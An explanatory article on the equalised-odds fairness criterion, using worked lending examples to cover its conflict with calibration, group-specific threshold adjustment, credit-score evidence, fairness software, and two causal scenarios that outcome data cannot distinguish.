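# Equalised odds and the question of whether a protected attribute was used

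## Protected attributes, error rates and what outcome data record

Equalised odds is a statistical criterion of fairness for systems that make yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. A system meets it when it makes errors at the same rates for every protected group, for instance for women and men. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, named the criterion and showed how to satisfy it. They also proved that a predictor that uses race and one that does not can produce exactly the same statistics. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, trace similar criteria to the educational testing of the 1960s and 1970s.

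A lender deciding on loan applications wants to predict the target, Y, which equals 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. It knows the applicant's features, X: income, debts, payment history and address. The protected attribute, A, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts decisions, and the lender may or may not have it on file. A learning algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to fit a score, R, which is higher when repayment is more likely. Comparing the score with a threshold gives a predictor, Ŷ, which equals 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".

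### Why not just delete the attribute?

Deleting race from lending data to keep it out of lending decisions is an example of "fairness through unawareness". Hardt and colleagues reject this approach because the remaining features usually still encode the protected attribute. A feature that carries information about the attribute is a proxy for it, and many weak proxies together can predict it well. Suppose a normally distributed feature has averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart in two equally large groups. Guessing someone's group from that feature alone succeeds about 54% of the time, while guessing from a hundred independent features of the same strength succeeds about 84% of the time.

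Proxies for protected attributes are easy to find in lending. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that a borrower's credit limit and latest bill both carry information about gender and are also the most influential predictors of credit risk. Proxies like these are hard to remove, because a lender that drops them loses much of its information about repayment.

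It is less clear how much models use such proxies in practice. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Machine learning could affect groups unequally in two ways: by reconstructing excluded characteristics such as race, which they call triangulation, or by fitting the relation between features and default more flexibly. According to their summary on the economics site VoxEU, the unequal effects came mainly from this flexibility. A disparity in the decisions of a model that isn't given race therefore does not prove that the model has inferred race from other features. But deleting race does not guarantee that the model hasn't inferred it, although that guarantee is the main reason for deleting it.

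Another simple rule is demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity, the rule that a lender must approve the same percentage of each group, for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it while choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. It also rules out perfect prediction when the groups repay at different rates. If 80% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a lender who approved exactly those people would break the rule. Hardt and colleagues wanted a criterion that a perfect predictor always satisfies, so they compared the groups among people with the same outcome.

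### Four hundred applicants

The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equivalently, Ŷ is independent of A given Y. Approval rates may still differ between groups, but only because repayment rates differ. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the condition for y = 1, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but people who would default need not. A score R satisfies equalised odds if R is independent of A given Y. Applying any single threshold to R then gives a predictor that also satisfies equalised odds.

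The term "false positive" is easy to misread because its meaning depends on which outcome is coded as positive. Research on criminal justice usually codes reoffending as positive, so a false positive is someone the tool labels dangerous who does not reoffend. In the lending example, repayment is the positive outcome, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

Here is a lender with 400 applicants, 200 in each group.

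| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 120 | 60 |
| Would repay, refused | 40 | 20 |
| Would default, approved | 10 | 30 |
| Would default, refused | 30 | 90 |
| True positive rate | 120/160 = 75% | 60/80 = 75% |
| False positive rate | 10/40 = 25% | 30/120 = 25% |
| Approval rate | 130/200 = 65% | 90/200 = 45% |
| Share of approved who repay | 120/130 = 92% | 60/90 = 67% |

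Equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points, and the reason lies in the base rates, meaning the share of each group that would repay: 80% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. A group with base rate p has an approval rate of

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When the groups share both rates, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times the gap between TPR and FPR. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the 20 points in the table. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, use this identity to show that only two things can close the gap. Either the base rates are equal, or TPR equals FPR. The second is not much of a way out. In one of their hypothetical mortgage cases the bank preselects 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups,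 which satisfies every criterion in play and which a lottery could do just as well.

Barocas and colleagues record the objection that the most accurate predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ, so requiring equal rates makes predictions worse than necessary for some group. They reply that a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses is harmed by the lender's poor prediction, and that unequal rates mean one group bears more of this harm than another. This reply is stronger where the lender can collect better data, which is what Hardt and colleagues wanted to give lenders an incentive to do.

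### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

The last row of the table points to a rival idea of fairness. A score is calibrated within groups if it means what it says in each of them:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

If a score is calibrated within each group, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, whichever group they belong to. The nearest equivalent for a yes-or-no predictor is predictive parity, which requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be the same in every group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold, because the scores above the threshold may be spread differently in each group. In the table, 92% of approved applicants repay in group 1 and 67% in group 2, so predictive parity fails badly.

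It had to. Write the base rate as odds, repayers to defaulters, and a simple rule links the quantities:

odds of repayment among the approved = odds of repayment in the group × (TPR / FPR)

Equalised odds fixes the last factor at 75/25 = 3 for everyone. In group 1 the odds go from 4 to 12, which is 120 repayers to 10 defaulters. In group 2 they go from 2/3 to 2, which is 60 to 30. The groups' odds therefore differ by the same factor among approved applicants as among all applicants. If the lender required 92% of approved applicants to repay in group 2 as well, while still approving 60 of its repayers, it could approve only 5 of the group's 120 defaulters. That is a false positive rate of about 4%, compared with 25% in group 1.

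In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived an equivalent formula to explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both were right, because the two groups had different base rates, and an imperfect tool with predictive parity must then have unequal error rates. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

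Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for scores. They asked for calibration within groups together with "balance": equal average scores across groups among people with the good outcome, and likewise among people with the bad one. Only two situations allow all of this at once, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a proof short enough to repeat. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. That average is also a mixture of the repayers' average score, m₁, and the defaulters' average score, m₀:

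p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

Balance makes m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (m₁ − m₀)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two base rates. If these differ, then m₁ − m₀ = 1, so every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

A calibrated score can come close to balance, and the same algebra gives the size of the remaining imbalance. A weighted average of the two imbalances equals the gap in base rates times (1 − (m₁ − m₀)), with m₁ and m₀ measured in group 2. Suppose that group's repayers score 0.5 higher on average than its defaulters. With base rates 40 points apart, as in the table, the imbalance averages 20 points. With base rates 12 points apart, as in the COMPAS data, it would average 6 points, though mathematics can't settle whether that counts as small. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real-world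 datasets in which plenty of models came close to meeting the conflicting criteria together once small disparities were tolerated. The algebra probably explains why that result is compatible with the theorem.

Calibration and equal error rates conflict when both are required of the same score or the same decisions. Barocas and colleagues point out that their proof for yes-or-no predictors does not cover a lender whose score is calibrated and whose decisions have equal error rates. In practice, such a lender can keep the calibrated score and set a separate threshold for each group, with some randomisation if necessary, which is essentially the adjustment that Hardt and colleagues propose. The lender then needs the protected attribute, A, when it makes each decision.

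### What the counts leave out

Every criterion so far for yes-or-no predictors can be checked from the eight counts in the first four rows of the table, one for each combination of the two groups, two outcomes and two decisions. Such criteria are observational, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of recorded data. Hardt and colleagues use "oblivious" for the narrower class of criteria that depend only on the target, the attribute and the prediction or score. Barocas and colleagues also allow observational criteria to use the features.

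An outsider can test for equalised odds without seeing the model. The formulas behind credit scores are trade secrets, but Hardt and colleagues could compare error rates on a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003 because the data included scores, race and later defaults.

The counts in the table are hard to obtain, though, because a lender does not normally learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The credit-score data partly avoid this by recording whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account, with any lender, over the following 18 to 24 months. This is broader than default on one new loan, and a person without credit has no account to fall behind on. The recorded outcome can also be a poor stand-in for the real one. Data on reoffending, for example, often record new arrests, which depend on policing as well as on conduct. If the recorded outcome is skewed, error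 rates that are equal when measured against it may be unequal for the real outcome.

Even perfect counts don't show how the lender made its decisions. It refused 40 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 who would have repaid. It may have read each applicant's race off the form and applied two thresholds, or applied one threshold to a score calculated without race. Hardt and colleagues therefore describe their framework as "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness", and add that a violation does not prove unfairness either.

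Adding more criteria of the same type has limited benefit. Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, satisfying any finite list of such criteria still leaves another that is not met. They count every statistical difference between the groups as potentially unfair, even differences nobody would object to, so their theorem is better evidence against certificates of fairness than against any particular predictor.

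### Three ways to use an attribute

"Did the lender use race?" can mean at least three things.

The plainest way to use a protected attribute A is directly, as an input to the decision, so the predictor has the form f(X, A). A group-specific threshold is direct use even when the score is computed without A, because applying the threshold requires knowing the applicant's group.

In reconstruction, the system infers A from other inputs. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which some function g recovers the attribute exactly from the features, so that A = g(X). Any rule f(X, A) can then be rewritten as f(X, g(X)), which makes identical decisions without taking A as an input. Exact recovery is rare, but features often reveal the attribute partially. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025)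 describes a possible instance in language models that set interest rates for simulated loan applicants. The experiment replaced the applicant's stated race with an indirect cue, such as the university attended, and the cue activated the same layers of the network as an explicit mention of race. This suggests that the models inferred race from the cue but does not establish it, because a layer of a language model handles many kinds of information at once.

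Training-only use means that the lender uses A to build the predictor but not to run it. The lender might, for example, penalise the learning algorithm for differences between the two groups' true positive rates. The finished predictor takes only X as input, so it treats two applicants with the same features alike, whatever their group. Lipton and colleagues call such methods "disparate learning processes" and warn that training-only use can turn into reconstruction, because if the features encode A well enough, a sufficiently powerful model will satisfy the constraint by inferring A from them. Recording A only to fill in a table like the one above is none of these uses, so long as the results do not feed back into the predictor.

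All three describe what the lender's system does with A. Whether A has influenced the features is a separate question that does not depend on the lender. Race can affect wealth, for instance through past discrimination, and wealth can affect repayment. A lender that scores applicants on wealth alone, without inferring race from it, does not use race in any of the three ways, even if race has affected their wealth. A feature can also be a good proxy for an attribute that does not cause it. Ethnicity does not cause a surname, but a surname is evidence of ethnicity because both come from a person's parents.

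## How to give a predictor equal error rates

Two quite different lending rules can produce the table of 400 applicants. Under rule one, the lender approves anyone with a good repayment record. In both groups, 75% of the people who would repay and 25% of those who would default have a good record. The lender therefore approves 120 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 1, and 60 repayers and 30 defaulters in group 2.

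Under rule two, the lender looks at income instead. The same applicants fall into three bands:

| | High income | Middle income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 120 | 30 | 10 |
| Group 1, would default | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Group 2, would repay | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Group 2, would default | 5 | 25 | 90 |

The lender approves only applicants with high incomes in group 1, but those with high or middle incomes in group 2. It again approves 120 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 1, and 20 + 40 = 60 repayers and 5 + 25 = 30 defaulters in group 2. All eight counts are the same as under rule one, so both rules satisfy equalised odds.

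Only rule two requires the lender to know each applicant's group. Under this rule, the lender refuses all 45 middle-income applicants in group 1 and approves all 65 in group 2, although those in group 1 are slightly more likely to repay (67% against 62%).

Rule one works because good records happen to be equally common among the repayers of both groups, and equally common among the defaulters of both groups. Few features meet both conditions. If a score does not already satisfy equalised odds, applying a single threshold to everyone generally won't satisfy it either, as Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. A lender can construct a rule like rule two with a procedure that Hardt, Price and Srebro published alongside their definition.

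### Adjusting a yes-or-no rule

Suppose the lender starts by approving applicants with middle or high incomes in both groups. No rule based on income and group is more accurate, because in each group repayers outnumber defaulters in the middle and high bands, and defaulters outnumber repayers in the low band. The rule classifies 315 of the 400 applicants correctly, or 78.75%. But it approves 93.75% of repayers and 62.5% of defaulters in group 1, compared with 75% and 25% in group 2.

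Hardt and colleagues leave such a rule as it is and adjust its decisions. The result, which they call a derived predictor, may depend only on the original decision, the applicant's group and chance. The lender works out the adjustment from past data on decisions, groups and outcomes, and then needs only the original decision and the group of each new applicant to apply it.

A derived predictor comes down to two probabilities for each group. Let u be the chance of approving someone whom the original rule approved, and v the chance of approving someone whom it refused. The group's new rates are

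new FPR = u × FPR + v × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = u × TPR + v × (1 − TPR)

We can plot each group as a point, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. The original rule puts group 1 at (62.5%, 93.75%) and group 2 at (25%, 75%). Refusing everyone in a group moves it to (0%, 0%), and approving everyone moves it to (100%, 100%). Reversing every decision moves group 1 to (37.5%, 6.25%) and group 2 to (75%, 25%). The lender can also choose among these four options at random, and by varying the probabilities it can move a group to any point in the convex hull of the four points, which is a four-sided region.

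Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie in both regions. The lender wants the point in the overlap with the smallest expected loss. The loss can be the share of wrong decisions, or it can give some errors more weight than others. The new rates and the expected loss are both linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves almost instantly. It always has a solution at a corner of the overlap.

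In the example, the useful corners are refusing everyone, approving everyone and the point (4/7, 6/7), which are 40%, 60% and 68.6% accurate respectively. To move both groups to the last point, the lender picks at random 3 in 35 approvals to withdraw in group 1 and 3 in 7 refusals to reverse in group 2. About 15 people in group 1 lose a loan and about 47 people in group 2 gain one, but about 39 of those 47 will default. These new loans account for about three-quarters of the fall in accuracy.

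Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less because only the true positive rates have to match. The lender withdraws one in five of group 1's approvals at random, which lowers that group's true positive rate to 75%, and changes nothing in group 2. Accuracy is then 72.5%. The false positive rates still differ, at 50% in group 1 and 25% in group 2.

The linear program can have more than one solution. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) give the case in which exactly half of all applicants would repay. Adding the same amount to all four probabilities then leaves accuracy unchanged, as long as they all stay between 0 and 1. So two lenders with identical data could both solve the problem correctly but approve different numbers of people.

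### Adjusting a score

A yes-or-no output discards information. The original rule treats high and middle incomes alike, so when the lender has to withdraw approvals in group 1, it picks them at random from both bands. It would do better to withdraw them from the middle band, where more people default, and it can do this if it keeps the income band as a three-level score.

Each threshold on a score puts each group at a point in the plot, and a group's points for all thresholds form its ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection). If the lender approves only high incomes, group 1 is at (25%, 75%) and group 2 is at (4.2%, 25%). If it also approves middle incomes, group 1 is at (62.5%, 93.75%) and group 2 is at (25%, 75%). The curves meet at (25%, 75%), so the lender can put both groups there without drawing lots. The result is rule two, which is 75% accurate,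 the best that any rule using only income and group can do under equalised odds.

The only change from the original rule is that the 45 middle-income members of group 1 lose their loans, and 30 of them would have repaid. All 200 members of group 2 get the same decision as before. Philosophers call this "levelling down" because it makes the better-off group worse off without helping the worse-off group. The user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns that the procedure can have this effect.

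Two groups' ROC curves often don't meet at any useful point, in which case the lender has to randomise. For each group, it chooses a lower and an upper threshold. It refuses everyone below the lower threshold, approves everyone above the upper one, and approves those in between at random with a fixed probability. This lets the lender place the group at any point between its ROC curve and the diagonal from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%), which represents approval by pure lottery.

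Since both groups must share the same point, the lender can use only the area that lies under every group's curve. The group for which the score predicts worst therefore limits accuracy for everyone. Equal opportunity doesn't have this limit. It requires points at the same height, and a continuous curve has a point at every height, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, a 2026 paper, restates the general result that fixed thresholds for each group also give the most accurate rule under demographic parity if the score varies continuously.

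### The price of equality in credit-score data

Hardt and colleagues tried their procedure on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. The data come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), for which the Board's staff matched a random sample of credit records with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. The scores are TransRisk scores from the credit bureau TransUnion, though Hardt and colleagues call them by the better-known name FICO. The lowest tenth of scores included 30% of Black people and 8% of non-Hispanic white people.

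The study's hypothetical lender makes money on people whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%, so one default cancels the profit from about 4.6 customers who repay. Hardt and colleagues calculated this lender's most profitable thresholds under five rules, using four racial groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white.

| Rule | What the lender does | Needs race for each decision? | Share of maximum profit |
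|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets the most profitable threshold for each group | Yes | 100% |
| Race-blind | Sets one threshold for everyone | No | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of non-defaulters in each group | Yes | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approves the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | Yes | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of each group | Yes | 69.8% |

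Only the race-blind rule ignores race, and it violates equalised odds. Under its single threshold, among people who would not default, Black people are much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. The maximum-profit rule uses race but earns only 0.7% more than the race-blind rule. In these data, then, a lender gains little profit by using race, but has to use it to equalise error rates by adjusting this score.

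Equalised odds costs the lender 19.8% of its profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity does. This is because the score predicts default better for white people than for the other groups, and only equal opportunity lets the lender benefit from the extra accuracy. The lender also lends more cautiously under equalised odds, so people of every race who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

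Hardt and colleagues wanted this cost to give lenders an incentive to collect better data. Under equalised odds, the cost doesn't shrink when the group that the lender predicts badly is small. They recommend adjusting a score only when the lender can no longer improve its features and data. Their argument is a sensible answer to the levelling-down objection if lenders respond by improving their data. The study doesn't test whether they would, and until they do, some people who would have repaid don't get loans.

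The profit figures depend on the choice of target. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account, rather than on a new loan, because the higher default rate makes the difference between equalised odds and equal opportunity easier to see. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for loans at the best rates, 18% of people default on at least one account, but only about 2% of new loans end in default. The order of the five rules is probably more informative than the exact percentages.

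### Is it better to build fairness in from the start?

Hardt and colleagues prove that a model can be trained without regard to fairness and corrected afterwards, with no loss of accuracy compared with other ways of satisfying equalised odds, if the original score is good enough. Let R* be the most accurate score, meaning the true probability of repayment given an applicant's features and group. Some predictor derived from R* and the group satisfies equalised odds and is at least as accurate as any other predictor that does.

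The proof starts with any rule that uses all the features and satisfies equalised odds. For each applicant, a new procedure picks another person at random from those with the same R* and group, and gives the applicant the decision that the rule would give that person. R* already contains all the information about repayment in the features and the group, so this swap doesn't change any group's error rates. The new procedure therefore satisfies equalised odds and is as accurate as the original rule, but uses only R* and the group.

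No lender has R*, but a good approximation is enough. Let d be the largest difference, across all groups, outcomes and thresholds, between the share of people who score above the threshold under the lender's score and the share who do so under R*. The loss of the best adjusted predictor then exceeds the minimum possible under equalised odds by at most 2√2 × d. If d is 0.01, the lender gives up less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. This guarantee is limited because a lender that doesn't know R* can't measure d.

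Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show that adjusting a predictor to equalise its error rates can greatly reduce its accuracy when no good score is available. In a version of their example adapted to loans, half of all applicants would repay. Group membership alone predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, repayment records alone do so 90% of the time, and records are unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. The most accurate yes-or-no rule approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Adjusting this rule to satisfy equalised odds lowers its accuracy to 50%, because everyone in a group has the same original decision and the lender can only choose among them at random. A rule that used records alone would satisfy equalised odds and be 90% accurate.

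Adjusting R* avoids this failure. In the favoured group, R* is 99% for people with a good record and 68% for people with a bad one. In the other group, the figures are 32% and less than 1%. A threshold of 80% for the favoured group and 20% for the other approves exactly the people with good records. But Woodworth and colleagues also show that the problem returns if the lender insists on a very simple model. A model limited to one feature would use group membership, since it predicts best, and the score would then leave out the information in the repayment records. They conclude that lenders should in general take equal error rates into account during training.

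Tang and Zhang (2022) prove a similar result for yes-or-no outputs in *Attainability and Optimality*. A predictor trained under equalised odds with all the features is at least as good as one that adjusts a finished yes-or-no predictor. This is consistent with the theorem about R*, because a score contains more information than a decision. For the 400 applicants, adjusting the decisions gives 68.6% accuracy, and adjusting the income score gives 75%.

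Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained about 11,000 models on six datasets. Their main tests used US census survey data to predict outcomes such as income and health insurance coverage, with race as the protected attribute. They compared 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods, with 50 settings of each. On every dataset, they could take the model with the most accurate underlying score, set thresholds separately for each group, and match or beat every other model at every level of inequality in error rates.

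Many earlier papers had reported improvements over simple adjustment, but Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in their comparisons. Some compared methods that started from different underlying models, and some compared a method that only approximately equalises error rates with an adjustment that does so exactly. To fix this, Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing", which resets the group thresholds of a model trained for fairness for accuracy alone, to show how good its underlying score is. They then adjust the competing scores to the same level of inequality.

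Hardt helped invent the adjustment procedure, so it matters that he and Cruz searched extensively for good settings of the rival methods and published their code. The result is convincing for data in tables, where the best algorithms probably get close to R*. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where that may not be true. On three of the five census tasks, a fairness method produced the model with the most accurate score, so such methods can still help find a better score. Some methods that constrain training can also work without the protected attribute at decision time, an advantage that a comparison of accuracy and error rates leaves out.

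### Can the rates be exactly equal?

Rules one and two equalise error rates exactly without drawing lots, but only because the numbers in the example allow it. Tang and Zhang work out the general condition for a rule without randomness. In each group, the rule approves some set of feature values. The share of repayers whose values fall in that set must be the same in every group, and so must the share of defaulters. Designing a rule for accuracy doesn't ensure that it meets this condition, and most such rules don't.

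Randomising some decisions makes exact equality nearly always possible. If a predictor does better than chance within each group, the groups' regions in the plot overlap above the diagonal, and any point there gives both groups the same error rates. The rule in Woodworth and colleagues' example doesn't meet this condition. It approves all of one group and none of the other, so it does no better than chance within either group.

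A random decision is hard to justify to the person it goes against, especially when the stakes are high. Tang and Zhang also worry that people will misuse a randomised predictor in ways that remove the randomness. For example, a loan officer could resubmit refused applications until they succeed, which would turn the predictor back into a fixed rule with unequal error rates.

A lender can avoid much of this by accepting rates that are nearly equal. Cruz and Hardt extend the linear program so that the rates may differ by up to a chosen amount. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removes the need to draw lots. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, a 2025 paper, takes a related approach. The designer first chooses error rates from each group's achievable region, then constructs a rule that has them.

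Even if the measured error rates are exactly equal, the true rates may differ, because the lender estimates them from a sample. Group 1 in the table has 40 defaulters, so its measured false positive rate of 25% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Woodworth and colleagues propose a test that can distinguish equal rates from a gap of a given size. For a gap of 10 points, 95% confidence and the table's mix of groups and outcomes, their guarantee requires about 103,000 applicants. That number covers the worst case, and a smaller sample will often be enough, but a few hundred cases are too few to certify that error rates are equal.

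The group labels in the sample may be wrong as well. Awasthi and colleagues consider a lender that calculates its adjustment from unreliable labels but knows each applicant's true group when it makes a decision. They prove that neither error-rate gap can end up larger than it was before the adjustment, under two conditions:

- Among people with the same outcome and true group, mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the original decisions.
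- For each outcome, the shares of people with wrong labels in the two groups add up to no more than 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, but the first needs care. The first is plausible if the lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but much less plausible if the lender uses the same features for both. Even a moderate violation can leave the error rates further apart than at the start.

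### What current software does

The 2026 paper *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes this kind of adjustment as a standard tool. Several free packages offer it, but they differ in ways that affect the result.

IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), part of the AIF360 toolkit, solves the linear program for yes-or-no outputs. It maximises the gap between the true and false positive rates and has no setting for the cost of each error. With the 400 applicants, it would return the point (4/7, 6/7), giving about 206 good loans and 91 defaults. It would return the same point even if each default cost three times what a good loan earned, in which case the lender would lose money and would do better to refuse everyone.

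The same code can also fail when a lender submits applications one at a time. It applies the probabilities by shuffling a batch of decisions and flipping the required fraction of them, rounding the number to flip down to a whole number. In a batch of one, any fraction below one rounds down to zero, so the program leaves the decision unchanged.

Fairlearn adjusts scores as well as yes-or-no outputs. Version 0.13.0 added an option for approximate equality for other criteria, but the package still enforces equalised odds exactly. In an example from the Fairlearn user guide, a model predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital. The unadjusted model predicts best for Asian patients, so the adjustment has to make its predictions worse for them. Each Asian patient has a 44.5% chance of being classified by a nearly fair coin toss instead of the score, compared with 7.1% for each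 white patient. The guide advises developers to consider carefully whether random decisions are acceptable in their setting.

The error-parity package, which Cruz and Hardt released with their study, supports approximate equalised odds. Its documentation, Social Foundations' *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, also describes settings for the costs of false positives and false negatives, so a lender can enter the actual cost of a default.

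All three programs need to know the group of every new applicant. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* lists this as a limitation, because the attribute may be unavailable or the law may not permit its use. Fairlearn warns that separate thresholds might count as disparate treatment in the United States or direct discrimination in the EU. Xian and Zhao (2024) offer an adjustment that can use a prediction of the applicant's group instead of the recorded one. This reconstructs the group, so the group still affects the decision.

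## Two scenarios that outcome data cannot tell apart

Rules one and two gave the lender the same eight counts, but an investigator with records of applicants' incomes could still have told them apart. In the paper that introduced equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues proved that better data do not always make this possible. They described two ways in which a protected attribute could be related to repayment, and chose the numbers so that both produce the same distribution of outcomes, groups and scores. The same score uses the attribute in one scenario but not in the other.

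### How the scenarios differ

In scenario I, a person's group affects whether they repay, through routes the lender does not observe. The lender does observe a feature, X2, that depends only on whether the person is a repayer or a defaulter. Hardt and colleagues suggest financial activity as an example for loans, and driving record for insurance. Repayers in both groups have the same distribution of X2, and so do defaulters in both groups, so a score equal to X2 satisfies equalised odds.

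However, X2 is less accurate than a score that also uses group membership. If most people in group 1 repay and most people in group 2 default, an applicant with a middling financial record is more likely to repay if they come from group 1. The most accurate score therefore adds points for group 1 and subtracts them for group 2, which looks like racial profiling. A lender without the attribute on file could do the same with a close substitute, such as the languages an applicant speaks at home.

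In scenario II, people's group affects a feature, X3, such as wealth or annual income, and X3 alone determines their chance of repaying. Two people with the same income are equally likely to repay, whatever their group, so the most accurate score is X3 itself. Few people would call a lender racist for using this score, but it violates equalised odds, because repayers in group 1 have higher incomes than repayers in group 2. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to lower group 1's scores and raise group 2's, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

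With arrows for what affects what, and the exact scores from their example, the scenarios compare as follows:

| | Scenario I: A → Y → X2 | Scenario II: A → X3 → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score, R* | A + X2 (uses A) | X3 (does not use A) |
| Equalised-odds score, R̃ | X2 (does not use A) | X3 − A (uses A) |

### The numbers

Half of the applicants belong to group 1, now coded A = 1, and half to group 2, coded A = −1. Repayment is coded Y = 1 and default Y = −1. This coding only shortens the formulas.

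In scenario I, the chance of each outcome depends on the group:

P(Y = y | A = a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ay))

So 88.1% of group 1 and 11.9% of group 2 would repay. The financial record X2 equals Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Repayers' records therefore centre on 1 and defaulters' on −1.

In scenario II, the incomes in each group come from a mixture of two normal distributions, both with variance 1. In group 1, 88.1% of incomes come from a distribution centred on 2 and 11.9% from one centred on 0. In group 2, 11.9% come from a distribution centred on 0 and 88.1% from one centred on −2. In general, group a has one distribution centred on a + 1, with weight 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), and another centred on a − 1, with weight 1 / (1 + exp(2a)). Income then determines the chance of each outcome:

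P(Y = y | X3 = x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yx))

An income of 0 on this scale means a 50% chance of repaying. Real incomes do not look like this, but the proof needs only one pair of scenarios that match.

Here are two applicants whose data could come from either scenario:

| | A | R̃ | R* | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Second applicant | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 27% |

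In scenario I, R̃ is the applicant's financial record. The second applicant has the better record, but R* ranks the first applicant higher because of their groups. In scenario II, R* is the applicant's income. The first applicant has the higher income, but R̃ ranks the second applicant higher because of their groups.

### Why the distributions are identical

The claim to prove is that Y, A, R* and R̃ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Since R̃ = R* − A in both, it is enough to check Y, A and R*. Their joint distribution is a product of three factors:

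P(A) × P(R* | A) × P(Y | R*, A)

The first factor is the same because each group contains half of the applicants in both scenarios.

The second factor is the distribution of R* within each group. In scenario I, R* = A + X2 = A + Y + noise. In group 1, R* centres on 2 for the 88.1% of people with Y = 1 and on 0 for the 11.9% with Y = −1. In group 2, R* centres on 0 for 11.9% and on −2 for 88.1%. These are exactly the mixtures that define X3 in scenario II, where R* = X3.

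The third factor is the chance of each outcome y given the score r and the group. In scenario II, this is 1 / (1 + exp(−2yr)) by definition. In scenario I, we derive it with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the chance of the outcome in the group by the likelihood of the record given that outcome.

The chance of the outcome in the group can be rewritten as

1 / (1 + exp(−2ay)) = exp(ay) / (exp(a) + exp(−a))

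The denominator is the same for both outcomes, so this part is proportional to exp(ay). The likelihood of a record x is proportional to

exp(−(x − y)² / 2) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2) × exp(xy)

Since y² is always 1, only exp(xy) differs between the outcomes. Multiplying the two parts gives exp(ay) × exp(xy) = exp(yr), where r = a + x is the value of R*. Dividing by the sum over both outcomes gives

P(Y = y | A = a, X2 = x) = exp(yr) / (exp(r) + exp(−r)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2yr))

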